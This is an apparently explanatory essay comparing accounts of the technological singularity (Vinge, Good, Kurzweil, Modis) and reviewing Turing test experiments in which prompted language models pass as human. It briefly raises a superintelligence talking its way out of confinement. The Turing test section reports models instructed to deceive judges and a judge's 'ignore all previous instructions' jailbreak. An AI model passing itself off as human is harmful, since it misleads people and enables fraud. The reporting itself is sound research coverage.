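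Claims about how fast the transition would happen are easier to support than claims about what would follow it, because the transition would start before the point where prediction fails. Vinge (2005), in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, distinguished a "soft takeoff", which takes years, from a "hard takeoff", which might take less than 100 hours and have no obvious precursors. Arguments for either must come from things people can study now, such as how much computing power AI research needs. Being unable to predict what follows the transition is no reason to expect the transition to be quick.

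Vinge clearly thought people could usefully prepare for the singularity. He hoped for a soft takeoff, and thought that in one it would be "a matter of life and death" for people to speculate about superhuman minds. If what follows the singularity were literally unknowable, preparation would be pointless, because nobody could tell whether a precaution would help or harm.

Critics challenged Vinge on this point in 1998. The economist Robin Hanson invited 34 people to comment on the idea for *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, and 13 did. Hanson himself argued that a creature with human-level cognition could understand higher levels at least in a general way, so the comparison between humans and goldfish fails. He also complained that the word "unknowable" had become a "mental block" that kept intelligent people from thinking about the subject.

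Vinge replied that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson. His intuition still favoured the strong claim, but he was willing to defend a milder one, that progress after superhuman intelligence would be "qualitatively less understandable" than past progress. He could even imagine that the self-aware part of a superhuman mind would be no deeper than a person, with extraordinary intuition underneath. Hanson (1998), in *Singularity*, was mostly satisfied, though he noted that Vinge still liked to use his earlier word. Vinge returned to "intrinsically unknowable" in 2003, then used the weaker "less knowable/predictable than before" in 2005.

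The milder claim is much more plausible, and much less dramatic. It leaves room for evidence about which predictions would survive.

### What could still be predicted

In *Unpredictability of AI*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2019) gives a short proof that prediction has some limit. If a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, that person could make the same decisions and would therefore be as intelligent as the superintelligence, which is impossible by definition.

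The proof assumes that the person works unaided. Someone who has an exact copy of a chess program can find its next move by running the copy, without being good at chess. Even if the proof succeeds, it shows only that the person can't predict every decision, which is a far weaker claim than that they can't predict any. Yampolskiy agrees that forecasts could still be better than random.

The developers of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov, couldn't predict its moves, but they knew it would try to win. Against a weak player, making a program stronger makes its victory more certain, even though its moves become harder to predict. Researchers call this combination "Vingean uncertainty", although it contradicts Vinge's strongest statements.

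Physics can also exclude some futures, as Michael Nielsen, one of Hanson's commentators, proposed. For example, chemists understand ordinary reactions well enough to be confident that no intelligence, however great, could use them to turn lead into gold. People in the tenth century would have been wrong about what the twentieth could do, and we may be wrong in the same way. This objection is weak for well-tested chemistry but much stronger for human psychology, where people keep discovering surprising ways to influence one another. It is therefore far safer to predict that a superintelligence can't break the laws of chemistry than that it can't talk its way out of confinement.

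Even well-established physical limits are little help in predicting what people care about. For example, the speed of light limits how fast a civilisation could spread, but it doesn't determine whether that civilisation would treat anyone well.

To predict what a system will bring about, forecasters need to know its goals. Nick Bostrom argued in the 1998 debate that people would create the first superintelligences and could influence their values, and that those values would then largely determine what the world became. Predicting outcomes from goals works well in chess, where programmers specify the goal and the rules never change. It works less well for a goal like "make the world better", which is Yampolskiy's example of a goal that builders may know only in abstract terms. If the builders don't know what their system is trying to do, its competence makes the future harder to predict.

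People who expect a good outcome have to show that the system's goals would be good, and people who expect a catastrophe have to show that its goals would probably conflict with human survival. Both claims are about how people build these systems, and the limit on prediction supports neither.

### How anyone could tell

Vinge listed several signs that the singularity was approaching. Automation would replace increasingly high-level work, and persistent technological unemployment would follow. Radical ideas would become commonplace sooner. He thought the time this took had already shrunk from decades to about eighteen months, though he allowed that he might just be losing his imagination with age. In 1998 he added that builders of the most powerful systems would give up conventional software engineering for less deterministic, more biological methods. That prediction has largely come true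 with neural networks.

He also described what failure would look like. Large software projects would collapse, and the usefulness of software would rise only with the logarithm of hardware power. Each thousandfold increase in computing power would then add the same modest amount to what software could do.

These signs bear on whether superhuman intelligence is coming, but a prediction limit is a claim about forecasts, so the natural way to test it is to record forecasts in advance and score them. If the limit were real, well-informed people's forecasts would get worse over time until they were no better than guesses, even on broad questions such as population or energy use.

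Failed forecasts alone wouldn't be enough evidence for Vinge's limit, because people have always made them. Von Foerster's population curve failed because people chose to have fewer children. Ulam recalls that von Neumann's guesses about the Second World War were mostly "amazingly correct", but that the calamity von Neumann thought extremely likely soon after the war never came. In both cases people could understand afterwards what had happened. Evidence for Vinge's limit would have to include successes by superhuman systems that experts couldn't explain even in hindsight, with the records and plenty of time.

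Faster change could also be mistaken for Vinge's wall. If ten years' worth of change happened in one, a one-year forecast might become as unreliable as a ten-year forecast is today, even though nothing had become incomprehensible. A fair test would compare forecasts across similar amounts of change rather than similar lengths of time. If those forecasts were as accurate as before, the world would have sped up without reaching the wall.

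## The singularity as accelerating growth, and where the three accounts conflict

Ray Kurzweil thinks technological change has been speeding up so regularly for so long that he can name the year of the singularity. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) defines it as a future period when change is so rapid, and its impact so deep, that human life will be "irreversibly transformed". Machine intelligence is essential to this account, but Kurzweil treats it as the latest product of a process that began with the first atoms.

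### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil calls this process the law of accelerating returns. Each stage of evolution goes faster because it uses the methods the previous stage produced. Kurzweil (2004) sums this up in *Kurzweil's Law*: evolution created humans, humans created technology, and humans now use technology to create better technology.

In a second feedback loop, people invest more in a technology as it becomes more cost-effective. The computer industry of the 1940s was a handful of projects, and by 2005 its revenue was more than a trillion dollars a year. Kurzweil concludes that the rate of exponential growth itself grows exponentially, which is the doubly exponential pattern.

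The law partly generalises Moore's law, which concerns transistors on a chip. Kurzweil instead tracks how much computation a dollar buys, whatever the hardware. He counts integrated circuits as the fifth "paradigm" of computing, after electromechanical machines, relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors, and he expected three-dimensional molecular circuits to be the sixth. He argues that the trend should outlive Moore's law because each paradigm eventually reaches its limits and another replaces it. He sees similar trends in communications, genome sequencing and brain scanning.

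In 2005 Kurzweil estimated that the power of information technology doubled about every year, and the rate of basic technical innovation every decade. From the slower trend alone, he calculated that the twenty-first century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the pace of the year 2000. That figure is a little high, since a pace that doubles smoothly every decade gives about 15,000 years. He seems to have credited each decade with the speed reached only at its end. The bigger problem is that nobody has a measure of "a year of progress" that covers both medicine and microchips, although computations per dollar are easy to count.

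Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, sets out the mathematics behind the law. If knowledge grows at a rate proportional to existing knowledge, it grows exponentially. Kurzweil gets double exponential growth by making the rate proportional to computing resources as well, which he assumes grow exponentially and independently of knowledge. Sandberg finds this assumption odd, because more knowledge should presumably make those resources grow faster too. If it did, the equations would have a literal singularity at a finite date.

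A very small change in the equation can cross that line. Growth of the form dx/dt = x(1 + log x) stays finite on every date, but dx/dt = x(1 + (log x)²) reaches infinity in finite time. Kurzweil defended the slower kind in a discussion with Vinge and the roboticist Hans Moravec. He argued that a network with twice as many users serves twice as many people, but that its value to each person rises only with the logarithm of its size. He had also ruled out infinite information in advance, so the curve stays finite partly by assumption.

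### From 2029 to 2045

Kurzweil gives two dates that people often confuse. He expects human-level AI by 2029, and has bet that a computer will pass a Turing test by then. *Machines of Loving Grace* quotes his forecast that such an AI will "do everything that any human being can do". He expects the singularity itself in 2045. *The Singularity is Nearer*, his 2024 sequel, keeps both dates.

Several things are supposed to happen in the sixteen years between them. A machine that matches human pattern recognition will also have computers' existing advantages, such as perfect recall, speed and the ability to copy a skill directly from another machine. Machines will gain access to their own designs and improve them in ever shorter cycles. Meanwhile, nanobots, robots about the size of blood cells, will travel through the brain's capillaries and connect its neurons to machine intelligence. The biological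 part of a person's mind will stay about the same size while the artificial part at least doubles in power every year, so most thinking will eventually be artificial.

In a Q&A on his website, Kurzweil calls the merger of people with technology "just the precursor" to the singularity, which he says comes when technical progress is too fast for "unenhanced" people to follow. People who have merged with the technology can presumably keep up, and he regards the resulting civilisation as still human.

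AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs the hardware calculation behind the year 2045. Kurzweil expected that in the early 2030s, $1,000 would buy about 10¹⁷ computations per second. If the world spends a trillion dollars a year on computers by then, it adds 10²⁶ computations per second annually. Kurzweil estimates that one human brain performs 10¹⁶ computations per second, so ten billion brains also perform 10²⁶. On these figures, by about 2032 the world would be adding as much computing capacity each year as all human brains have combined.

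Kurzweil doesn't count the events of the early 2030s as the singularity. He dates it to the year when newly created machine intelligence is a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence today. AI Impacts reasonably asks why the earlier events wouldn't already be a profound disruption.

The calculation also requires computing per dollar to double about every five months if spending stays flat, because a billionfold increase between 2032 and 2045 is thirty doublings. If it kept doubling once a year, as Kurzweil reported in 2005, the threshold would be reached around 2062. The 2045 date depends on the doubly exponential part of his law, which is the hardest part to check.

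Kurzweil's descriptions of the threshold vary as well. The Kurzweil Library's *Ray Kurzweil claims singularity will happen by 2045* quotes him as saying that humans will multiply their "effective intelligence a billion fold". PC Gamer's *Google's AI visionary says we'll 'expand intelligence a millionfold by 2045'* gives the same date with a figure a thousand times smaller. That difference is about ten doublings and should have moved the date by years, so Kurzweil seems more committed to 2045 than to the quantity meant to determine it.

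The AI part of his schedule has held up much better than the rest. In 2005 he expected scientists to understand all the regions of the brain in detail within two decades, but they don't. He also expected machines of the 2020s to build almost any physical product molecule by molecule from cheap raw materials. Nothing close to that exists, with three years of the decade left. AI has advanced quickly without either. If this continues, human-level AI will arrive well before the technology for merging with it, and the years after 2029 could look more like Good's forecast than Kurzweil's.

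### The missing knee

An exponential curve has no particular point where it turns sharply upward. Kurzweil wrote in 2005 that technology was reaching such a point, the "knee of the curve", where an exponential trend becomes noticeable and soon turns explosive. Modis (2012) points out in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* that the apparent bend moves when the vertical scale changes. For example, a quantity that doubles every year is always at an eighth of its final height three years before the chart ends, so it seems to take off just before the end, whether the chart ends in 2005 or 2045.

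Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, accepts that an exponential "looks the same everywhere" but says its effect changes. When the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, doubled three times in a few years, from 10,000 nodes to 80,000, only a few thousand scientists cared. Ten years later, another three doublings took the network from 10 million nodes to 80 million, with far greater consequences.

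This is a good reply, but it means that the threshold depends on society, not on the curve. No one could have worked out from the Arpanet's growth rate that tens of millions of nodes would matter and tens of thousands wouldn't. A forecaster likewise needs a separate reason to think that a particular amount of computing will transform human life, and a billion times all human intelligence looks like a round number chosen to be safely large.

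### Does growth level off?

Modis, a physicist who works on forecasting, thinks the larger mistake is to expect exponential growth to continue at all. He argues that natural growth follows an S-curve, in which the rate depends on both how much has grown and how much room is left. Rabbits in a fenced field multiply quickly at first, then more slowly as they approach the number the grass can feed.

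The early part of an S-curve is almost indistinguishable from an exponential. When growth has reached a fraction p of its ceiling, the matching exponential is higher than the S-curve by p/(1 − p). The gap is about 1% when p is 1%, 15% when p is 13%, and 100% at the halfway point.

Modis argues that a growth process can't have a serious impact on society until it reaches roughly a tenth of its ceiling. He places this point, the "knee" of the curve, at between 7% and 13% of the ceiling for American oil production, transistors per chip and world population. If Kurzweil's technologies are at their knees now, they can grow at most about fourteenfold more, which is far too little for a singularity.

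This argument depends almost entirely on the rule about a tenth of the ceiling, and that rule is wrong for computing. Intel's leading chip in 1990 had about 1.2 million transistors, when computers had already changed office work. Blackwell, an AI chip that Nvidia announced in 2024, has 208 billion. In 2012 Modis expected less than eightfold growth from the chips of the day, which had about 3 billion transistors. The increase to Blackwell was more than sixtyfold, although Nvidia achieved some of it by joining two pieces of silicon. Modis also expected internet use outside America and the European Union to level off at 33% of the population, but by 2024 about two-thirds of the world's population was online.

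An S-curve fit can also give very different ceilings for the same quantity, depending on the period it covers. Modis's fit to world population since 1900 levels off this century. His fit to the past two thousand years has a ceiling of 1.75 trillion people in 2700, give or take 75%.

Kurzweil agrees that each technology follows an S-curve, but he expects a new technology to take over as each one levels off, and he thinks any final ceiling is too far away to matter before the singularity. Modis answers that a series of S-curves forms a larger S-curve, which also levels off. Modis must be right eventually, since physics limits how much computing a given amount of matter can do. But if computing were at 1% of its ceiling, the data would look the same as if it had no ceiling, so past growth can't show how much is left. Kurzweil's record here is better than Modis's so far, even though the molecular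 circuits he expected to replace silicon haven't replaced it.

### The milestones and the moving present

Kurzweil's best-known chart, "Countdown to Singularity", covers events from the origin of life to the personal computer. The horizontal axis shows how long ago each event happened, and the vertical axis shows the time until the next one. Both scales are logarithmic. The points lie close to a straight line, and the time between events gets shorter towards the present.

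An obvious objection is that Kurzweil chose the events. He replies that the pattern also appears in fifteen lists from other sources, including the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the astronomer Carl Sagan. But Modis, who collected this data, acknowledges its weaknesses. One list came without dates, so he added them himself. Another consisted of his own guesses, and a third was an assignment that a biology professor posted online for a class.

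Adding more lists wouldn't solve the main problem, which is that people remember recent events better than distant ones. Someone once told Modis that Facebook belonged on the list because it was as important as the internet. He wonders whether anyone in a thousand years will know what either was, and admits that fading memory alone could produce the whole pattern.

The milestones do at least allow a test. When Modis fitted an exponential to them, it predicted new milestones in about 2009, 2015 and 2018, and one every six days by 2022. An S-curve predicted the next one in about 2033. In a later update, *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, Modis counts none of the three that the exponential predicted. Some people would count recent AI as a milestone, and Modis suggests that AI could be part of the one due around 2033, but there was clearly no world-changing event every six days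 in 2022.

Kevin Drum (2005) noticed another problem with the chart in a *Washington Monthly* blog post. It stopped about thirty years before the book came out, and when he extended the line to 2005, it implied that major inventions should be arriving about a week apart. Kelly argues in *The Singularity Is Always Near* that the chart would have shown the singularity happening at whatever date it was drawn, even if Benjamin Franklin had drawn it in 1800.

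Kurzweil calls Drum's extension "utterly invalid". He says a forecaster can extend such a line only when the time axis has an ordinary scale, and that the chart shows only that change has accelerated.

If each gap between events is half of the time left until the present, an event 1,000 years ago is followed by events 500, 250 and 125 years ago, and infinitely many fit in before today. This is the hyperbolic pattern again, with its infinite point on whatever date the chart uses as "now". Kurzweil is right not to extend the line, but the chart then can't support 2045 over any other year, because moving "now" by forty years barely shifts points that are thousands or millions of years old.

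Kelly's argument applies to exponential growth, which looks the same from every date, but not to hyperbolic growth. A hyperbola such as von Foerster's population curve goes to infinity at a fixed date, no matter when someone looks at it. The argument also does little to undermine Kurzweil's date of 2045, which he derives from the price of computing and not from the milestones.

Kelly's title may also be too strong, because something important can happen at a point where the curve looks ordinary. Language and writing, Kelly's own examples, transformed human life even though nobody noticed a break at the time. Replying in the comments on a 2026 repost of the essay, someone who appears to be Kelly agrees that a "phase transition" in how the world is organised could come "any day now".

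### The three accounts compared

| | Intelligence explosion | Limit on prediction | Accelerating growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers it? | Machines that can design better machines | Greater-than-human intelligence of any kind | Long-running exponential progress, ending in a merger of people and machines |
| Is it sudden? | It can be, if each improvement makes the next one come faster | It can be; Vinge allowed for anything from hours to years | No, although it would look sudden to people who had not merged |
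| Can anyone predict it? | Partly, from how AI research responds to effort, but not from past trends alone | Its approach, roughly; what follows, much less | Yes, to within a few years, along with the outline of what follows |
| Does it require AI? | Yes in Good's version | No; enhanced humans would be enough | Yes, but AI becomes part of people |

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky made the same three-way division in a short essay on the "schools" of singularity thought (Yudkowsky, 2007). He gave each school a modest "core claim" and a more ambitious "strong claim". The core claims, which support one another, are that technological change feeds on itself, that minds better than ours would make the future different in kind, and that improved intelligence can be used to improve intelligence further.

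The strong claims don't fit together nearly as well:

- Accelerating change follows curves smooth enough to predict when particular technologies will arrive.
- The future after smarter-than-human intelligence is absolutely unpredictable.
- Self-improvement runs away like a nuclear chain reaction, with each improvement leading to more than one other of similar size, until it reaches superintelligence.

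Yudkowsky gives the example of someone who extends Moore's law past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to make predictions about 2099. Nobody can make such predictions if the second claim is true, and if the third is true, progress will have stopped following Moore's law long before then.

Kurzweil does almost exactly this when he forecasts that machine intelligence will be trillions of trillions of times more powerful than human intelligence by the end of the century. His book also quotes Vinge and Good, one after the other, in support. Yudkowsky complains about "Singularity paste", in which writers mix the three ideas together. He is even more annoyed by people who read a blog post about a newspaper article and conclude only that some nerds expect something huge to happen.

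### How deep the conflict goes

The conflict over prediction is fairly minor. Kurzweil says that seeing past the singularity is difficult but not impossible, and Vinge retreated to a similar position when Hanson pressed him. Only the word "absolutely" in Yudkowsky's second strong claim creates a direct contradiction.

In his survey, Sandberg finds nine meanings of "technological singularity" in the literature, although he agrees that these three accounts are the main groups. Some of the others are very different. In one, the singularity is the moment when growth stops accelerating and begins to slow, which is close to the opposite of what most people mean.

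Sandberg's most solid finding is that a growth model needs only slightly increasing returns to produce radical growth. This applies whether what grows is knowledge, an economy or machine intelligence, so Good and Kurzweil rely on related mechanisms. He also finds that growth would probably become extremely fast if people could cheaply copy minds that do skilled work. In a model by Robin Hanson, machines that substitute for human workers make the economy double in months instead of years. These machines don't have to be more intelligent than people, so economic growth could explode without the superintelligence that Good and Vinge considered essential.

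The disagreement about speed is much more serious. Kurzweil and Good both expect machines to improve themselves, but Kurzweil thinks this will keep the trend on its existing curve once humans are too slow to do so, while Good argues that it will break the trend.

Doubling times shrink in Chan and colleagues' software model, so thirty doublings, or about a billionfold increase, would take about nineteen months. Kurzweil allows sixteen years between human-level AI and his billionfold threshold. The comparison is rough, because one figure describes software and the other the total amount of machine intelligence, and the software model can't be expected to hold for thirty doublings. But if it were even approximately right and human-level AI arrived in 2029, Kurzweil's date of 2045 would look far too late.

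In an older model, the same mechanism can produce both timetables. In 1985 the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff assumed that machines with near-human ability would join the computer science community and speed up improvements in computing. Sandberg calculates how long the solution to the resulting equation takes to become infinite. If spending on AI initially adds the equivalent of the whole existing community each year, it takes 4.6 years. If it adds a tenth as much, the time is about 11 years, and for a hundredth it is 21.5. Kurzweil's sixteen years falls inside this range, so in this model the difference between a fast explosion and something like his schedule depends mostly on spending.

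The speed of an intelligence explosion also depends on physical bottlenecks. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* describes an explosion driven by better software alone, one that also needs better chip technology, and a "full-stack" explosion that needs more chip factories too. Building factories takes much longer than training a new model. An explosion that had to wait for them would be slower and spread over more of the economy, which is closer to what Kurzweil describes. According to *What are the differences between a singularity*, an explainer on the Effective Altruism Forum, Paul Christiano expects a slow takeoff but still thinks an intelligence explosion is "very likely".

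Long-run historical data can't settle this. Sandberg notes that it bears on accelerating growth but probably can't support or refute an intelligence explosion or a limit on prediction. Even if Kurzweil's charts are all accurate, they describe a period when humans did the research, and the dispute is about what happens when humans no longer do it. The best evidence will come from the first few years after AI reaches human level. Kurzweil will have been right about the speed if AI capability then stays roughly on its earlier trend, and Good will have been right if decades of expected progress arrive within a year or two.

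## What the Turing test measures and which machines have passed it

Kurzweil has bet that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029. At least three language models have passed a short version of the test, with ordinary people as judges. The version in Kurzweil's bet is much longer, and nobody has shown that a machine can pass it.

### Turing's game

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?", which he considered too meaningless to discuss, with one based on a guessing game. An interrogator types questions to a man and a woman in another room and has to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, while the woman tries to help. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's place.

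Everyone communicates in writing, so the interrogator can't judge by looks or voices. The interrogator can ask about almost anything, and Turing's examples include a request for a sonnet, a chess problem and a sum. His imaginary witness takes about 30 seconds to add 34957 to 70764 and answers 105621, which is off by 100. Turing doesn't comment on the error, but slips like this would help a machine pass as human. He notes that slow, inaccurate arithmetic would immediately give away a man pretending to be a machine, and by the same logic, fast, perfect arithmetic would give away a machine.

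A machine could think and still fail the Turing test because it is too different from a person. Turing called this objection "a very strong one", but it didn't worry him, because it doesn't apply to a machine that passes. The philosopher Jack Copeland, in an introduction to Turing's paper, argues that Turing never meant to define thinking. On Copeland's reading, passing the test is arguably enough to show that a machine thinks, but a machine that fails may still think.

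Copeland uses this distinction to answer an objection that Claude Shannon and John McCarthy raised in 1956. In principle, a computer could pass the test by looking up its replies in a table of every possible conversation, and looking things up presumably isn't thinking. Copeland replies that this would refute a definition of thinking, which has to hold in every conceivable world, but not a practical test for machines in this one. With only 26 letters and the space, there are about 10⁴²⁹ possible messages of 300 characters, while the observable universe has around 10⁸⁰ atoms, so any real machine that passes must be doing something other than using such a table.

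Turing also predicted that in about fifty years computers would play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes. He expected this to take about a billion bits of storage, or 125 megabytes. He was too optimistic about both the date and the memory. LLaMa-3.1-405B, one of the models that eventually passed, has 405 billion parameters and needs thousands of times as much storage.

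### How the rules change the result

Turing left many of the rules open, including the pass mark. His 70% figure was only a forecast. It implies that machines would fool interrogators at least 30% of the time, and some people have since treated 30% as the pass mark. Turing's own question was whether interrogators would be wrong as often with a machine as with a man imitating a woman. Copeland points out that the original party game is therefore part of the scoring. If men fooled the interrogator in 40% of games, a machine would have to do so in 40% too.

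A third option is 50%, the rate at which interrogators would pick the machine if they were guessing. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) uses this threshold and is the main evidence that any machine has passed.

The number of parties in the test also affects a machine's score. In a two-party test, the judge talks to one witness and decides whether it is human. A trusting judge who calls nearly everyone human will give any machine a high score. In an earlier two-party study, judges took GPT-4 for a human 54% of the time and GPT-4o 77% of the time, after researchers told the models what kind of person to imitate. In a three-party test, the judge talks to a person and a machine and must choose which one is human, so general trustfulness doesn't help the machine. Judges in earlier three-party tests picked out older language models more than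 90% of the time.

A longer conversation lets the judge ask more questions, and a skilled judge has a better idea of which ones to ask. Five minutes leaves time for few questions when the judge has to type to two witnesses at once. In Jones and Bergen's five-minute games, the typical length was eight messages, enough for about four questions and four answers.

### ELIZA and Eugene Goostman

People worried about gullible judges long before language models existed. ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s, followed simple hand-written rules, and its best-known script imitated a psychotherapist. Some users still attributed human qualities to it, a tendency now called the ELIZA effect.

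The best-known early claim of a pass came in June 2014 from the organisers of a contest at the Royal Society in London. *Turing Test success marks milestone in computing history* (University of Reading, 2014) reports that a program called Eugene Goostman, posing as a 13-year-old boy, convinced 10 of 30 judges (33%) that it was human in five-minute conversations. The organisers' pass mark was anything over 30%, so 10 was the fewest judges it could convince and still pass.

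Murray Shanahan, an AI researcher, rejected the claim in Imperial College London's *DoC Professor disputes whether computer 'Eugene Goostman' passed Turing Test*. He pointed out that the organisers had turned Turing's forecast into a pass mark. By their standard, he said, a chatbot called PARRY had already passed in 1972, when it convinced 48% of psychiatrists that it was a person with schizophrenia. He also objected that the designers had bent the rules by making Goostman a Ukrainian child, which excused its limited communication.

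Shanahan was clearly right about the pass mark. His complaint about the character is harder to apply consistently, because a well-chosen character also helped the language models that passed later.

### Jones and Bergen's experiment

Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists who worked together at the University of California San Diego, released their results as a preprint in March 2025, and *PNAS* published an expanded version in May 2026. They preregistered the experiments, recording their hypotheses in advance.

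The original participants were 126 undergraduates and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each person played eight rounds, four as the judge and four as the human witness. The judge saw two conversations side by side, one with a person and one with an AI system, and had up to five minutes to decide which was which. After exclusions, 1,023 games remained.

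Jones and Bergen tested two OpenAI models (GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o), Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, and ELIZA. Every language model received a prompt saying that it was in a Turing test and should convince the judge it was human. The prompt also included background such as recent news. Some models also got a persona prompt, which told them to act like an introverted young person who uses slang and knows internet culture. The software delayed each AI message according to its length, since an instant reply would have looked suspicious.

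The win rate is the share of games in which the judge picked the AI as the human.

| AI system | Undergraduates | Prolific | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

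Judges picked GPT-4.5 over the real person almost three times out of four when it was given the persona prompt, but it lost most of its games without it. Jones and Bergen had chosen the persona after an exploratory study of five prompts and seven models, so these figures show what a carefully prepared model can do. A chatbot without such preparation would do much worse, if only because it would admit to being an AI.

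Which systems passed depends on the pass mark:

| Pass mark | Systems that meet it |
|---|---|
| Wins more than 30% of games overall | GPT-4.5 and LLaMa, with or without the persona |
| Not significantly below 50% in either group of judges | GPT-4.5 and LLaMa, with the persona |
| Significantly above 50% in both groups | GPT-4.5, with the persona |

Jones and Bergen use the middle standard. Its weakness is that a machine can pass for lack of evidence, since a small enough experiment would find almost no machine significantly below 50%. This makes LLaMa's result with the undergraduates doubtful, but not GPT-4.5's. LLaMa won 49 of 108 games, which is compatible with a true win rate of about 36% to 55%, so those judges may have been modestly better than chance at telling it from a human.

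### Why they included ELIZA

Another weakness of a 50% standard is that if inattentive judges picked at random, every machine would win half its games and seem to pass. Jones and Bergen included ELIZA to check for this. Judges identified the human in 77% of the games against ELIZA, so they can't all have been guessing.

Some of the judges may have been guessing, though. If every vote for ELIZA came from a guess, then nearly half the judges in those games were guessing, because a guess is right half the time. But the judges' explanations suggest that not all of these votes were guesses. Many chose ELIZA because it didn't behave the way they expected an AI to. One wrote, "I don't think AI would be so rude".

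Random guessing pulls every win rate towards 50%. It could make a weak program look better than it is, but it couldn't raise GPT-4.5's win rate to 73%.

ELIZA's score also shows how low the 2014 pass mark was. Among the Prolific judges, the 1960s program won 27% of its games, just short of the 30% that was hailed as historic.

### What the judges asked

Turing imagined interrogators asking about poetry, arithmetic and chess, but these judges mostly made small talk. In 61% of games they asked about things like the witness's day or job, and in 50% they asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences. They tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. In 19% they asked whether the witness was human.

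Judges often asked about the weather or human experiences, but these questions were among the least effective, perhaps because models train on enormous amounts of text in which people describe their experiences. Judges did best when they typed something bizarre or tried a "jailbreak", such as telling the witness to ignore all previous instructions. Few judges tried this, and those who did may have been better judges to begin with.

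The judges' most common reasons concerned the witness's style of writing (27%), such as a typo, and the flow of the conversation (23%). Many judges cited a gut feeling. One of the reasons that most often led to a correct verdict was that the witness didn't know something, which judges took as a sign of being human. A machine that answers every question correctly is therefore at a disadvantage, as Turing's example of the sum suggests.

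Knowing about language models or using chatbots often didn't consistently help judges. The undergraduates did better than the Prolific judges, possibly because they could ask about campus life, but they too chose GPT-4.5 over their fellow students in most games.

### Fifteen minutes instead of five

After the preprint, Jones and Bergen added a third experiment to address the objection that five minutes is too short. They recruited 205 more people from Prolific, who played 396 games of fifteen minutes each. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn by then.

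GPT-5 won 59% of its games with the persona prompt, LLaMa won 56% and ELIZA won 17%. Both language models passed again by the 50% standard. GPT-5's lead over the human witnesses was only marginally significant.

Jones and Bergen conclude that the models don't pass just because judges are short of time. That seems right for fifteen-minute tests, but the extra time may have helped the judges. In the fairest comparison, between two groups of Prolific judges who faced the same programs, LLaMa's win rate fell from 65% to 56% with more time, and ELIZA's fell from 27% to 17%. Either drop could be due to chance. If they are real, judges with an hour or two might do considerably better. Jones and Bergen leave tests of that length to future work.

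The reason GPT-5 did worse than GPT-4.5 is less clear. The judges had more time, the model was different, and Jones and Bergen had originally picked the persona because it worked well with the older models.

### Intelligence or humanlikeness?

Jones and Bergen suggest that the Turing test measures "humanlikeness" rather than measuring intelligence directly. More precisely, they think it measures how well a witness behaves as the judge expects a human to behave and avoids behaving as the judge expects an AI to. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen points out that AI can already answer many questions faster and more accurately than people, and says of the test, "Increasingly, it's measuring humanlikeness."

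The best evidence for this is the effect of the persona prompt, which doubled GPT-4.5's win rate, from 36% to 73%, without changing the model. GPT-4.5 was just as intelligent without the prompt. The scores of GPT-4o and ELIZA are further evidence, because they were about the same even though few people would consider the two equally intelligent.

Jones and Bergen argue that superficial tricks, such as slang and lower-case typing, can't fully explain why the models passed, because the machine has to seem more human than a real person, not just plausibly human. This argument is weaker if judges go mainly by style, because a machine with the right style can then beat a person who types formally, even if that person would seem far more human in a deeper conversation. The human witnesses also had no coaching. Jones and Bergen acknowledge that people might have matched the model if they too had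 played an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang.

But style alone isn't enough, because the model also has to keep up a coherent conversation about whatever the judge brings up, which ELIZA's simple rules can't do. Some conversational ability seems necessary, but no amount of it is sufficient if the machine doesn't also act like a person. Bergen similarly thinks the models can seem human, but may be less able to work out for themselves what seeming human would take.

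Judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human so often that, in a sense, they could tell it apart from people. Someone who reversed every verdict in those games would have found the human 73% of the time, better than the 70% that Turing forecast for an average interrogator. Jones and Bergen respond that people also differ in how human they seem, so one person could easily beat another in the same game. That is a reasonable defence of calling the result a pass. But the result also suggests that judges could learn to do better, since they already respond to differences between GPT-4.5 and people but draw the wrong conclusion from them. The judges in this experiment never found out whether their verdicts were right.

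If people do learn, the test will get harder. A machine passes by matching what judges expect at the time, so a pass in 2025 depends partly on what judges expected in 2025. Those expectations should change as people spend more time with AI.

The test can still provide evidence about ability. A judge can ask about physics or the plot of a novel, and a machine that kept up with hours of expert questioning would have shown a great deal. A machine that passes after five minutes of mostly small talk has shown that it is good at small talk. Even that skill has practical consequences. Jones describes the test as "a game about lying for the models", and a program that strangers can't tell from a person is useful for fraud.

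AI researchers now rely on the Turing test much less than its fame might suggest. *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), from the Cambridge research centre CHIA, describes an article in *Science* that says the field largely abandoned the test as a formal benchmark years ago. The article argues that the test's focus on humanlike intelligence still influences how people talk about AGI and superintelligence.

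### Other recent tests

Several newer experiments change the format, and a machine that passes in one format may fail in another. Turing deliberately excluded voices from his game, and in spoken conversation machines were still fairly easy to detect. *Human or Machine?* (2026) found that people correctly classified about 73% of recorded dialogues overall, and 84% of those between a human and a machine.

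*The Collective Turing Test* (2025) tested whether people could tell real group discussions on social media from ones that a language model had written. The small open model Llama 3 70B fooled participants more often than GPT-4o did, which is further evidence that how humanlike a model seems doesn't depend only on its general ability. Longer discussions weren't significantly easier to identify.

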